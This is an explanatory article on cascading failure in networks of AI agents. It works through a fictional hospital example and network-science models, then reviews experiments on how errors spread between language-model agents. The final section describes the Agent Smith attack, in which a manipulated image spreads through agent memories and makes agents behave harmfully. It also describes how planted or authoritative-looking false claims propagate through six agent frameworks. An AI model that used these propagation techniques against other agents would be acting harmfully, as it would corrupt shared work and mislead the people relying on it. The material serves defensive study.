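# Graceful and cascading failure in networks of AI agents: kill switches, decoupling and other controls

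## What graceful and cascading failure mean

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it plan, use tools and act repeatedly towards a goal. When agents depend on one another's work, the effects of a fault in one of them can vary widely. In what engineers call graceful degradation, the system loses about as much work as the faulty agent used to do, and the most important services continue. In a cascading failure, the fault spreads from agent to agent until those services stop. Hammond, Chan and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that society should adopt safety-critical systems of agents only if they fail gradually. Both terms come from older fields such as power supply and reactor safety, and their definitions apply to agents with a few adjustments.

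### Agents and the links between them

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop in which it plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system if they can affect what the others do or know, and a link is any channel through which they do so. Links include messages, files that one agent writes and another reads, and shared tools, such as a booking system in which one agent's reservation leaves no slot for the next. Two agents that run on the same underlying model may have the same weaknesses even if they exchange nothing.

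An orchestrator is an agent that assigns tasks, and a sub-agent is one it starts to carry out one of those tasks. Coding assistants already work this way. Outside coding, Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that firms had many agents but rarely connected them deliberately, so evidence about large networks has to come mostly from experiments and older kinds of network.

The arithmetic here uses a fictional hospital network with invented figures. Twenty hospitals each run 50 agents, 1,000 in all, which order medicines, allocate beds and schedule staff. In each hospital, one agent is the orchestrator and the other 49 are its sub-agents. The hospitals also message one another about surplus stock and free beds.

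### Graceful degradation as a curve

Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, describe graceful degradation as agents that keep working at reduced performance, such as by switching to simpler or more cautious policies. This description doesn't specify how much reduction still counts as graceful, but a curve can make that precise. Let $f$ be the share of agents that have failed and $S(f)$ the share of essential service that the system still delivers, so that $S(0) = 1$. If all agents did equal shares of the essential work and none depended on another, the curve would be the straight line $S(f) = 1 - f$. Degradation is graceful when the curve stays near or above that line and has no sudden drop. A system is brittle when its curve drops sharply while $f$ is still small.

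Suppose the essential service in the hospitals is filling medicine orders on time. The table gives the percentage of orders filled under four arrangements.

| Agents failed | Each agent works alone | Sub-agents need their orchestrator; random failures | Sub-agents need their orchestrator; orchestrators fail first | Any 10 agents can fill a hospital's orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 96 | 0 | 100 |
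| 10% | 90 | 81 | 0 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 0 | 50 |

Where sub-agents need their orchestrator, a sub-agent's work counts only if both are still running, so random failures leave roughly $(1 - f)^2$ of the work. The zeros appear because the 20 orchestrators make up exactly 2% of the 1,000 agents, and if those 20 fail and no human steps in, everything stops. A curve measured with random failures can therefore look good without showing what losing a few well-connected agents would do.

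The last column assumes that failures are spread evenly across the hospitals and that any agent can take over medicine orders. When half the agents have failed, each hospital has 25 left and needs only ten of them for the orders. Bed allocation and staff rotas suffer before medicine orders do. This is graceful degradation, in which a system gives up its essential functions last.

*SIGMA* (2026), a study of traffic control, gives a small real example of such a curve. Its controller uses a language model to set priorities and falls back to a simpler configuration whenever the model fails. If the model fails with probability $p$, the expected performance is $(1 - p)J_{\text{full}} + pJ_{\text{QW}}$, a straight line between full performance $J_{\text{full}}$ and fallback performance $J_{\text{QW}}$. In simulation, the controller kept operating but performed worse as failures became more frequent.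 But the simulation drew each failure independently, so one failure could not cause another, and the line is not evidence about cascades.

Someone also has to decide which agents count as failed. A crashed agent is easy to spot. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case, "gray failure", in which an agent still answers its neighbours in the correct format but the quality of its work has dropped for a sustained period. The usual check, a regular signal that the agent is still running, does not detect this. An occasional wrong answer does not count as gray failure, since healthy agents give those too.

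### Cascades and common causes

A cascade is a sequence in which the failure of one component causes others to fail. Its size is the number of secondary failures, meaning those that would not have happened without the first. If a hospital's orchestrator crashes and its 49 sub-agents fall idle, the cascade's size is 49. It doesn't spread beyond the hospital, so it disables only 5% of the network.

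Failures can cascade among agents without any agent crashing. Reid and colleagues use the term "cascading reliability failures" for errors that one agent passes on and the next accepts as valid input. Suppose the buying agent in one hospital misreads its stock of an antibiotic as 4,000 vials when it holds 400, and offers the surplus to the other 19 hospitals. Their buying agents then cancel their orders. All 19 agents have followed their instructions, but on false information, and within days all 20 hospitals run short. The initial fault and its 19 secondary failures involve only 2% of the agents but affect every hospital.

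Cascades can also cross from one kind of system to another. Xing and Lin point out that a bug in system software can disable the AI software running on it, along with the agents. A European definition on Fraunhofer's *Cascading Failure* page covers the same pattern between infrastructures, where a disruption in one breaks a component of another and so disrupts that one too.

Common-cause failures look much like cascading failures from outside. The international technical report ISO/TR 12489, quoted in the IADC Lexicon's *Common Cause Failure* entry, defines them as failures of different items that result from a single event and "are not consequences of each other". Suppose the national list of medicine codes contains an error, and the buying agents of all 20 hospitals read the list directly on the same morning. All 20 agents fail, but none of them has made another fail.

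The practical test is to ask what would have happened if someone had cut off the first faulty agent in time. In the antibiotic case, the other 19 hospitals would have been fine. With the code list, isolating one hospital would have changed nothing, and the useful remedies are to correct the list or stagger the adoption of new versions. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) similarly says that errors spread through strongly coupled agents mainly because the agents rely on one another, not because each independently reaches the same decision.

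Whether failures count as common-cause or cascading can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. If another agent compiled the faulty code list, the 20 failures have a common cause if the system is only the buying agents, but they are a cascade from the compiling agent if it is the whole network. The two kinds of failure can also occur together, as when a bad update disables 50 agents at once and hundreds more then fail because they needed those agents' output.

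### Redundancy and fail-safe design

Redundancy means having more than one component for the same job, so that the job survives the loss of one. It works well against independent failures. The vocabulary of the IEC, the international standards body for electrical engineering, notes that common causes make it less effective, and Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give formulas for how much less. In their arrangement three agents answer the same question and a voter keeps what the majority report. If the voter fails with probability $\theta_V$, and at least two of the agents fail with probability $\Phi$, the arrangement fails with probability

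$$\theta_V + (1 - \theta_V)\,\Phi.$$

If three agents each fail 10% of the time, independently, and a voter that never fails takes their majority answer, the system's failure probability is $\Phi = 3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3$, or 2.8%, compared with 10% for one agent. If half of each agent's failures instead come from a shared cause that defeats all three at once, $\Phi$ rises to about 5.8%. If the agents are independent but the voter fails 5% of the time, $\Phi$ is 7.7%, and adding more agents cannot bring it below 5%.

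Tunctürk and colleagues also tested voting in an experiment where agents read saved pages from the European Chemicals Agency and extracted the official hazard statements for nine substances, ten times each. On the substances with several statements, an agent built on GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, one on Gemini 2.5 Flash in 7 of 69, and one on a small Qwen model in 30 of 70. A majority vote of the three failed in 1 of 70. Voting therefore protected well against the weakest model's errors but showed no advantage over the best model, although nine substances are too few to reliably distinguish the vote from the best agent. Voting also cannot correct a wrong input that an earlier agent passes to all three.

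Fail-safe design accepts that a component will fail and arranges for the failure to do little harm. In a lift, for example, springs clamp the brakes shut when the current goes, so the lift is useless but nobody falls. Similarly, an ordering agent could place no order when its data conflict and pass the case to a pharmacist. Redundancy is meant to keep the service going, whereas a fail-safe component gives up some of it, so a hospital may well want redundancy for one function and fail-safe behaviour for another.

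Misdiagnosing a failure leads hospitals to spend money on the wrong fix. If they respond to the code-list error by adding a second buying agent each, they will have 40 agents making the same mistake. If they respond to the false antibiotic surplus by buying a different model for each hospital, messages carrying the false figure will still reach every hospital, and the new models may well accept it.

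### Perrow's two conditions

The best-known theory of why some systems are prone to cascades comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He named two conditions, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for interactions between components that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. It defines tight coupling as a condition in which a change in one part quickly affects many others, with little slack in between.

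Complexity lets small failures combine in ways no designer foresaw, and coupling then spreads the effects before operators understand what is happening. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, reserves the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries very hard to be safe and the system fails anyway. He therefore excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he blames on management. He concluded that a system with both complexity and coupling should perhaps not exist if it could also cause a catastrophe.

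In the hospital network, the bed agents might estimate tomorrow's discharges partly from medicine orders, and the staffing agents might set rotas from those estimates. A late delivery of antibiotics could then leave a ward short of nurses through a dependency that nobody had mapped. Someone will probably notice if each step waits for a morning meeting, but if all the steps happen within seconds, the coupling is tight. Reid and colleagues warn that agents work fast enough for a failure to outpace any human response.

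That does not make every group of agents prone to normal accidents. In some of the narrowly scoped customer-service systems that Reid and colleagues describe, only one agent is active at a time and it receives the whole original request. These are about as simple and loosely coupled as multi-agent systems get. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that applying Perrow to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the interactions in it, not just the label "complex".

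Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's two conditions but not his pessimism. They argue that Perrow saw redundancy as the only engineering remedy, though he was right that it adds complexity. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. But engineers can also simplify a design or decouple its parts. On this view, the safety record of air traffic control is evidence that deliberate decoupling works. The system divides the sky into sectors, limits how controllers hand over aircraft between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time.

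The objection is strong against the claim that such accidents are inevitable, but it misreads Perrow to some extent. He later explained that his book contrasted tightly integrated systems with networks of modules, in which a failure in one module does not spread to the rest, and that his call for abandonment concerned systems that nobody could divide this way, such as existing nuclear plants. People still dispute how often a system can be split without losing its intended function. The question remains open for networks of agents, and the answer directly affects how much the hospitals should let their agents communicate with one another.

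### Two hard cases

When supply falls short, grid operators sometimes cut off some customers on purpose so that the rest of the grid keeps running. This load shedding is not cascading under the definition from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. According to ps-wiki's *Cascading* page, NERC defines cascading as the "uncontrolled successive loss" of parts of the system, which nobody can keep from spreading beyond an area that studies have marked out beforehand. A simple count of secondary failures would include load shedding, since thousands of homes lose power after one power station fails. The count should therefore exclude losses that an operator chooses and can limit.

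Agents can shed load too. Suppose the hospitals share a stock service that can answer 800 requests a minute, and all 1,000 agents send one request in the same minute. Without load shedding, requests time out, the agents send them again and the queue grows. If the service instead refuses 200 requests about staff rotas, every medicine order goes through and $S$ stays at 1, although a fifth of the requests go unanswered and some managers don't get their rotas. If it refuses 200 requests at random, about a fifth of the medicine orders fail as well. Load shedding is therefore graceful only when someone has chosen correctly which requests to drop.

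A complete stop is harder to classify. It is always the worst result on the curve, because $S$ falls to zero at once, but the harm depends on what the system does. Stopping an assistant that drafts letters hardly matters, since the letters can wait, while stopping a system that dispenses medicines can be dangerous. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a US health agency's note on Perrow's book, describes a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain period once it has started. According to the note, hospitals are the only health care organisations that would meet that description.

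Besides the curve, we therefore need to know how long each service can be missing before patients come to harm. A stop can also interrupt work halfway, for example when an agent has cancelled an order with one supplier but not yet placed it with another. The safe state is the condition in which a stopped system does least harm. For the dispensing system, this may mean that repeat prescriptions continue and pharmacists take over everything new.

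## How a local fault spreads

Whether a fault stays with one agent or reaches hundreds depends largely on what the agents pass to one another. A false stock figure, for example, spreads differently from a backlog of work. Four models from network science describe the main ways a fault can spread. They were developed for power grids, the internet and social fads, so each needs some adapting to apply to AI agents.

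### Branching

The simplest model treats a fault as an infection. Each faulty agent passes its fault to $R$ others on average, each of those passes it to $R$ more, and so on. One initial fault then leads to an expected total, including itself, of

$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - R} \quad \text{for } R < 1.$$

If each faulty agent causes an average of $R$ others to become faulty, and $R$ is below 1, then $\theta$ initial faults lead to an expected total of $\theta/(1 - R)$ faulty agents. A single initial fault leads to an expected total of 5 at $R = 0.8$ and 20 at $R = 0.95$. A bad data feed that misleads three agents leads to an expected total of 15 at $R = 0.8$. Small changes in $R$ matter most near 1, and reducing $R$ from 0.95 to 0.9 halves the expected total. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004) applied this much older theory to power grids in *A branching process approximation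 to cascading load-dependent system failure*.

Totals can vary widely around these averages. Suppose the number of agents that each faulty agent infects follows a Poisson distribution, as is usual when many agents are exposed and each has a small chance of infection. At $R = 0.95$, 39% of faults infect no other agents, but the standard deviation of the total is about 87, more than four times the mean. A system that has survived dozens of harmless faults may therefore still have an $R$ close to 1.

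When $R$ is exactly 1, the probability of a cascade of size $r$ falls roughly in proportion to $r^{-3/2}$. A cascade of 100 failures is therefore about 1/32 as likely as a cascade of ten. If harm grows in proportion to size, the larger cascade still contributes about a third as much expected harm as the smaller one. Dobson and colleagues point out that large cascades dominate the risk if harm grows faster than $r^{3/2}$.

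When $R$ is above 1, the sum grows without limit, so the formula no longer applies. A cascade then either dies out early by chance or keeps growing until it runs out of healthy agents. With Poisson infection and $R = 1.1$, a single fault has about an 18% chance of starting a cascade that keeps growing. At $R = 2$ the chance is about 80%, and all the components fail about that often in Dobson and colleagues' 1,000-component version of the model. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes the same change in terms of cascade size. Up to $R = 1$, the frequency of cascades falls smoothly as their size increases, but above 1, cascades are either small or huge.

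Agents differ in how many others they mislead. In the case of the false antibiotic surplus, the first buying agent misled 19 others, who misled nobody, so an estimate of $R$ from the first step would have greatly overpredicted the spread. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) accounts for such differences by using a separate average for each pair of component types. Suppose a faulty orchestrator misleads three sub-agents on average, a faulty sub-agent misleads 0.2 orchestrators through its reports, and neither misleads its own kind. Every two steps multiply the number of faults by $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$, so the cascade dies out. If sub-agents mislead 0.4 orchestrators instead, the factor is 1.2 and the cascade can grow. With more types, it can grow if the largest eigenvalue of the table of averages exceeds 1.

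Dobson and colleagues recommend designing and running a system so that $R$ stays below a chosen maximum under 1. The usual alternative is to list the likely sequences of failure and prevent each one, but a large system has too many to list. However, keeping $R$ low generally means running the system below the load it could carry.

The model assumes that separate chains of infection never reach the same agent. In a hospital with 50 agents they soon would, and growth would slow as faulty agents messaged others that were already faulty. The model also assumes that each failure has a single earlier failure as its cause. This describes overload poorly, because many earlier failures may each add a little to the load that makes an agent fail.

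### Load redistribution

When an agent fails, its work may go to others, and the extra work may make them fail too. Suppose ten agents each handle 85 requests a minute, and the survivors divide a failed agent's requests equally. If one fails, the load on each of the other nine rises by about 9.4 requests a minute, to 94.4. They can absorb this if each has a capacity of 95, but if each has a capacity of 94, all nine are overloaded at once and the whole group fails.

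Nine agents that can each handle 94 requests a minute can handle 846 of the 850 requests, so refusing four requests a minute would have kept all nine running. A second failure before anyone repairs the first would overload even the group with a capacity of 95, because the eight remaining agents would receive 106 requests each. In general, $n$ equal agents can absorb one failure if each has spare capacity of at least $1/(n-1)$ of its normal load, which is 11% for ten agents and only 0.1% for 1,000.

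That last figure is reassuring only if the survivors really do share equally. In many networks a few components take most of the diverted load. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, modelled a network in which every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them. The load $L_j$ on node $j$ is the number of shortest paths through it, and its capacity is

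$$C_j = (1 + \alpha)L_j,$$

where the tolerance $\alpha$ is its share of spare capacity. When a node fails, traffic takes new shortest paths. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails as well, which diverts traffic again, and the process repeats until no node is over its limit. The new overloads need not be anywhere near the first failure, as *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025) notes, and nobody has yet fully worked out where they will strike.

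Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes, a few of which had very many links, and removed the node with the highest load. When each node could carry 20% more than its normal load, this shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Even when each node could carry twice its normal load, the largest connected part of the network shrank by more than 20%. Removing a node at random usually did almost nothing, because most nodes carried little traffic. A network in which every node had exactly three links had no cascade after either kind of removal, even with only 5% spare capacity. They concluded that large cascades need both a very uneven distribution of load and the loss of one of the busiest nodes.

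The ten-agent example is simpler than this, since its load spreads evenly and doesn't follow paths. It is closer to another model that Dobson and colleagues analysed, in which each failure adds a fixed load $P$ to every other component. If the initial loads of $n$ components lie evenly between $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$, the cascade behaves approximately like branching with

$$R = \frac{nP}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}.$$

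In a network of 1,000 agents with loads between 45 and 95, where each failure adds 0.04 to every other agent's load, $R$ is $40/50 = 0.8$. If managers give the less busy agents more work, so that loads run from 65 to 95, $R$ rises to 1.33. It rises because more agents are close to their limit when the first one fails, even though the busiest agent's load hasn't changed.

### Thresholds

Some agents change course only after enough of their peers have. Watts (2002) modelled this in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, where a component fails once at least a fraction $\varphi$ of its neighbours (the components it is linked to) have failed. Watts was mainly interested in people who choose films or technologies by watching one another, but he also applied the rule to failures.

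Suppose each hospital's bed agent stops accepting transfers once 18% of the hospitals it watches have stopped. An agent that watches five hospitals stops as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%, but an agent that watches six doesn't stop until a second one has, because one in six is only 17%. Watts calls an agent vulnerable if one failed neighbour is enough to stop it, which is true when it has at most $1/\varphi$ neighbours, where $\varphi$ is the threshold (here 0.18).

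One failure can spread across a large network only if the vulnerable agents are themselves linked into a cluster that runs through it. For random networks, Watts derived the condition

$$\sum_k k(k-1)\,\rho_k\,p_k > z,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of agents with $k$ neighbours, $\rho_k$ is the probability that such an agent is vulnerable, and $z$ is the average number of neighbours.

A link from an agent that has just failed leads to an agent with $k$ neighbours with probability $kp_k/z$, since agents with more neighbours are at the end of more links. That agent fails with probability $\rho_k$ and then exposes its $k - 1$ other neighbours. Summing the product of these three quantities over all $k$ gives the average number of new exposures that each exposure causes. This is the $R$ of the branching model, and the condition is that it exceeds 1.

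The table applies the condition to random networks in which every agent has a threshold of 18%.

| Average number of neighbours | $R$ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.34 |

With very few links, the network consists of small fragments, and a failure cannot spread beyond the one it starts in. Adding links joins the fragments and makes large cascades possible. With still more links, however, most agents have more than five neighbours, so a single failed neighbour is no longer enough to make them fail. An ordinary infection, by contrast, spreads more easily as the average number of links rises (*Epidemic processes in complex networks*, 2014). Extra healthy neighbours do not protect an agent from an infected one, whereas under a threshold rule they reduce the fraction of its neighbours that have failed. The best number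 of links therefore depends on how the fault spreads.

In 1,000 trials on a 1,000-node network near the upper limit, Watts found that almost every cascade died out after a few failures, but one spread to essentially the whole network. Nothing distinguished the failure that started it from the others in advance. A long run of small failures is therefore weak evidence that such a network is safe.

Watts found that large cascades are possible in a wider range of networks when agents' thresholds vary, because some agents then combine a low threshold with many links. In networks where the number of links varies widely, large cascades are less likely if the first failure is random, because the agents that fail easily have few neighbours to pass the failure to. But the best-connected agents in those networks are disproportionately likely to start a large cascade if they fail first.

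The condition also assumes that the first failure is tiny compared with the network. A common-cause failure breaks that assumption. If a bad update disables 20% of the agents at once, a typical agent loses about 20% of its neighbours. That exceeds its 18% threshold however many neighbours it has, so extra links no longer protect it.

### Interdependent networks

A control network needs electricity, and the power grid may need the control network. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled this mutual dependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (published in *Nature* in 2010). They paired each node in one random network, A, with a node in another, B. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network.

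The failure goes back and forth:

1. Some nodes in A fail, and so do their partners in B.
2. The losses break A into a main cluster and some fragments. The nodes in the fragments fail, and their partners in B fail with them.
3. B has different links, so these new losses cut off other nodes there, whose partners in A then fail.
4. The process repeats until both networks have the same working nodes, or none.

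Let $p$ be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, $k$ the average number of links per node within each network, and $P$ the share still working at the end. For one network alone, and for two coupled networks with the same $k$, the results are

$$P = p\,(1 - e^{-kP}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P = p\,(1 - e^{-kP})^2.$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that a node has a connection to the main cluster. It is squared in the second equation because a node and its partner must both have a connection. With an average of four links, the equations give these values.

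| Nodes removed at the start | Working at the end, one network | Working at the end, two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |

The single network declines gradually and reaches zero when 75% of its nodes are gone. The coupled pair collapses when about 39% are gone, with nearly a third of its nodes still working just before the collapse. The drop is sudden because the bracket in the second equation is squared. When $P$ is small, the bracket is roughly $kP$, so reducing the cluster to a tenth of its size reduces the right-hand side of the first equation to about a tenth, and the two sides can stay equal all the way down to zero. In the second equation, the right-hand side falls to about a hundredth, so a small working cluster cannot sustain itself. In general, the main cluster disappears at $p = 1/k$ in a single network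 and at $p = 2.4554/k$ in a coupled pair.

Coupling also reverses the effect of hubs, the nodes with very many links, which normally help a network survive random failures. Buldyrev and colleagues found that coupled networks with hubs collapse sooner than those with the same average number of links spread more evenly, because a hub may depend on a partner with only one or two links.

The collapse is not inevitable. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) reviews later versions of the model in which some nodes need no partner, for instance because they have batteries. In random networks without geography, the decline becomes gradual once the share of dependent nodes falls below a critical value. It can also become gradual if small fragments can keep working. Near the critical point, even a cascade that ends in collapse goes through a long stage in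 which few nodes fail per round, and the review suggests that a small intervention at that stage could stop it.

### Do these models predict real grid failures?

Power engineers have objected to such models because electricity follows Kirchhoff's laws rather than spreading from neighbour to neighbour or taking the shortest path. When a line fails, its current shifts to parallel lines, and the next line to fail may be hundreds of miles away.

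Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared the two approaches on 40 areas of the eastern North American grid. For each set of failed nodes, they used only the network map to calculate how many generators the remaining nodes could still reach, then simulated the blackout with approximate power-flow equations. The correlation between the two results was 0.477, and many failures that cut connections by less than 10% led to very large blackouts. The broad trend did agree with Motter and Lai. Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power blacked out 72% of the load on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes. So a map of connections gives some idea of which nodes to protect but is a poor guide to how far a particular failure will spread.

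Researchers disagree about whether coupling two networks makes failures more likely to spread. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014), Korkali, Veneman and colleagues connected a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid to a communication network and removed nodes at random. In a version of the Buldyrev model, more coupling always made the system weaker. They then tried three models with power flows, in which operators could use the communication network to find overloaded lines and reduce load before the lines failed. More coupling helped when communication nodes had reliable backup power, and even when they sometimes failed after local power cuts. It did harm in the third model, where losing a communication node immediately shut down the generators and customers at the same place. Korkali and colleagues consider that case unrealistic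 for a well-designed grid.

In *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014) agree that mutual dependence can cause cascades but regard power-flow equations as essential for studying them. Buldyrev and his co-author Shlomo Havlin have since conceded much of the point. Their review with Valdez states that the 2010 model "cannot be directly applied" to a grid and its control system, which the 2010 paper had mentioned only as an illustration. This is mainly because part of a grid can often keep working after it separates from the rest. Valdez and colleagues still defend simple models for finding out what kinds of behaviour are possible, because an engineering model has so many parameters that the underlying mechanism is hard to see.

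That defence is reasonable, but the models still cannot forecast a particular failure. The power-flow results are also simulations, based on equations that Korkali and colleagues admit become inaccurate in very large cascades. The results differ because the Buldyrev model includes the harm a link can do but leaves out its benefits, and this explanation is the part that applies best to agents. A message channel between two hospitals, for example, can carry both a false stock figure and its correction.

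### Which mechanism fits which link

The branching model fits the spread of false outputs when an agent accepts what a single sender tells it. The number to estimate is how many other agents act on one wrong message and pass the error on. If agents need confirmation from several independent sources, the threshold model fits better, and extra sources help protect against the error. They don't help if they all copied their information from the same place.

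The load model applies to overloaded tools. When agents share a booking system or a stock service, a failed server's requests go to the other servers, and agents add to the load by repeating requests that went unanswered. Spare capacity should be measured at the busiest points, because one orchestrator or database can be almost full even when the system has ample capacity on average.

Threshold models fit agents that imitate their peers, such as bed agents that close to transfers because others have closed, or buying agents that hoard a medicine because others have begun to hoard it. Watching more peers makes an agent steadier if it reacts to the fraction that have moved, but easier to set off if it reacts as soon as any two have moved.

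Shared infrastructure fits the Buldyrev model only if the infrastructure also depends on the agents. If a data centre fails and stops the 1,000 agents running in it, that is a common-cause failure with no feedback. But if some of those agents managed the data centre's cooling or assigned work to its servers, losing servers would stop agents, and losing agents would stop more servers. Even then, few agents fit the model's rule that a node fails when it is cut off from the main cluster. A hospital's agents, for example, can often go on ordering medicines after losing contact with the other 19 hospitals. A sudden collapse is more plausible where every agent needs a central service, such as a login server, and that service needs the agents.

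One incident can involve more than one of these mechanisms. If the shared stock service slows under load, some buying agents may fall back on yesterday's figures and offer other hospitals a surplus that no longer exists. The overload has then produced a false output, and adding capacity to the stock service will not withdraw the messages already sent.

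## Cascades observed among AI agents

Researchers test whether faults spread among AI agents by planting an error in one agent and counting how many others use it. Most of these experiments involve only three to five agents, and the researchers choose the error in advance. Evidence about larger groups comes mainly from incidents, where it is harder to tell a cascade from a common-cause failure.

### Early experiments

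Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs, and planted a manipulated image in the memory of one. The image made an agent behave harmfully and also made it likely to show the image to its next partner, and almost every agent soon became infected. In each pair one agent asks and the other answers, and the image passes only from the asker to the answerer. Let $\beta$ be the chance that the image infects the partner in such a chat, and $\gamma$ the chance per round that an infected agent recovers. An infected agent then infects at most $\beta/2$ others per round, for an average of $1/\gamma$ rounds, so the infection dies out if

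$$\beta \le 2\gamma.$$

This is the branching condition again, with $R = \beta/2\gamma$.

In the same year, Huang and colleagues made single agents faulty in groups with different structures (*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*). Groups in which one agent supervised the others lost less accuracy than chains or groups of equals. Later experiments, which used ordinary false statements instead of the manipulated image, suggest that a supervisor protects a group only if the fault starts in another agent.

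### One false claim in six frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a group of agents as a graph in which an arrow runs from agent $j$ to agent $i$ if $i$ reads what $j$ writes. They then follow a single false claim. If $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ relies on the claim in round $t$, then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + (1-s_i(t))\Big[1-\prod_{j}\big(1-\beta s_j(t)\big)\Big],$$

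where the product runs over all the agents whose output $i$ reads. Here $\beta$ is the chance that one agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in a round, and $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops it. The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one source convinces agent $i$.

While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if

$$\beta\rho(A) > \delta,$$

where $\rho(A)$ is the size of the largest eigenvalue of $A$, the table that records who reads whom. For five agents that all read one another, $\rho(A)$ is 4. For a hub that exchanges messages with four workers, it is 2. If agents drop a claim half the time, so that $\delta = 0.5$, the claim spreads in the group where everyone reads everyone once $\beta$ exceeds 0.125, and in the hub arrangement once $\beta$ exceeds 0.25.

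The condition is misleading for a chain, where each agent reads only the one before it. There $\rho(A)$ is zero, so a claim should not spread widely, yet in a five-agent chain that Xie and colleagues ran, it reached 92% of the agents on average. The condition describes growth as a claim circulates over many rounds, which can't happen in a chain. But the claim can still visit every agent once, and if agents almost never drop it, they all end up holding it. Xie and colleagues treat the condition as a rough guide, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

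To estimate $\beta$ and $\delta$, they gave one of five agents a random codeword and counted how many agents' outputs contained it, running 20 trials of five rounds for each layout. No agent could have come up with the codeword alone, so its appearance in other agents' outputs is clear evidence that it passed between them, although repeating a codeword is not the same as believing a claim. The fitted curves follow the observed ones closely, but this is a weak test of the model because two adjustable parameters were fitted to only four points on each curve.

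Xie and colleagues' main experiment used six popular software frameworks for building groups of agents. LangChain and MetaGPT arrange agents in a chain, LangGraph and CrewAI connect workers to a hub, and AutoGen and CAMEL let all agents read a shared conversation. Each group had three or four agents, including a reviewer. The researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice about a move to a new data source, and the reviewers didn't reliably stop it. Every agent adopted it in five of the frameworks, and 89% did in LangChain.

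These figures overstate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because the researchers put the notice into the first agent's own system instructions, which an agent normally has good reason to trust. In a separate test, they sent an agent a false claim as a plain message and measured how often it ended up in the group's finished work. The rate was near zero in almost every combination of framework and task, although it reached 47% when MetaGPT agents solved mathematics problems. When the researchers made the message look like a legitimate part of the job, the rate rose to between 77% and 100% in every framework except CrewAI, where it was 32% to 52%. Whether an error spreads therefore depends heavily on how much authority it appears to have. Among the hospitals, a false stock figure in an official-looking notice would be more dangerous than the same figure in a passing remark.

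Xie and colleagues also found that an error planted in the hub reached 100% of agents in both hub arrangements, CrewAI and LangGraph. When they planted it in a worker, it reached 16% in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. If those figures are average shares of agents, as elsewhere in the experiment, the worker that received the error often failed to repeat it, since one agent repeating it in a group of four would already give 25%. The hub is still clearly the worse place for an error. This qualifies Huang and colleagues' finding, because a supervising agent can filter its workers' mistakes but passes its own to everyone.

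The other weakness is what they call consensus inertia, in which a group becomes harder to correct as it builds more work on an error. A correction at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, at step 4 after 2.9 rounds and at step 6 after 3.9. These figures show how much work would have to be redone, but they don't show whether agents reject late corrections, because a later correction will nearly always come after more contaminated work either way.

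Xie and colleagues tested a remedy, a filter between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It sends claims that contradict the record back to the sender for rewriting, and either checks new claims or labels them as uncertain. Across three frameworks and three ways of inserting the error, the finished work stayed free of the false claim in an average of 89% of runs with the lightest checking and 94% with the strictest, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. The lowest rate for any single combination was 58%, with light checking in LangGraph. Strict checking used about 58,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) per usable result, nearly three times as many as light checking.

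Blocking false claims mattered more than detecting them. When the filter marked false claims but let them through, only 3% of runs stayed clean, about the same as the 2% with no filter. Blocking must also leave the agents able to finish their work. A rival method that replaced suspicious messages with a placeholder kept the false claim out of 79% of results, but only 11% of its runs produced a result that was both clean and usable.

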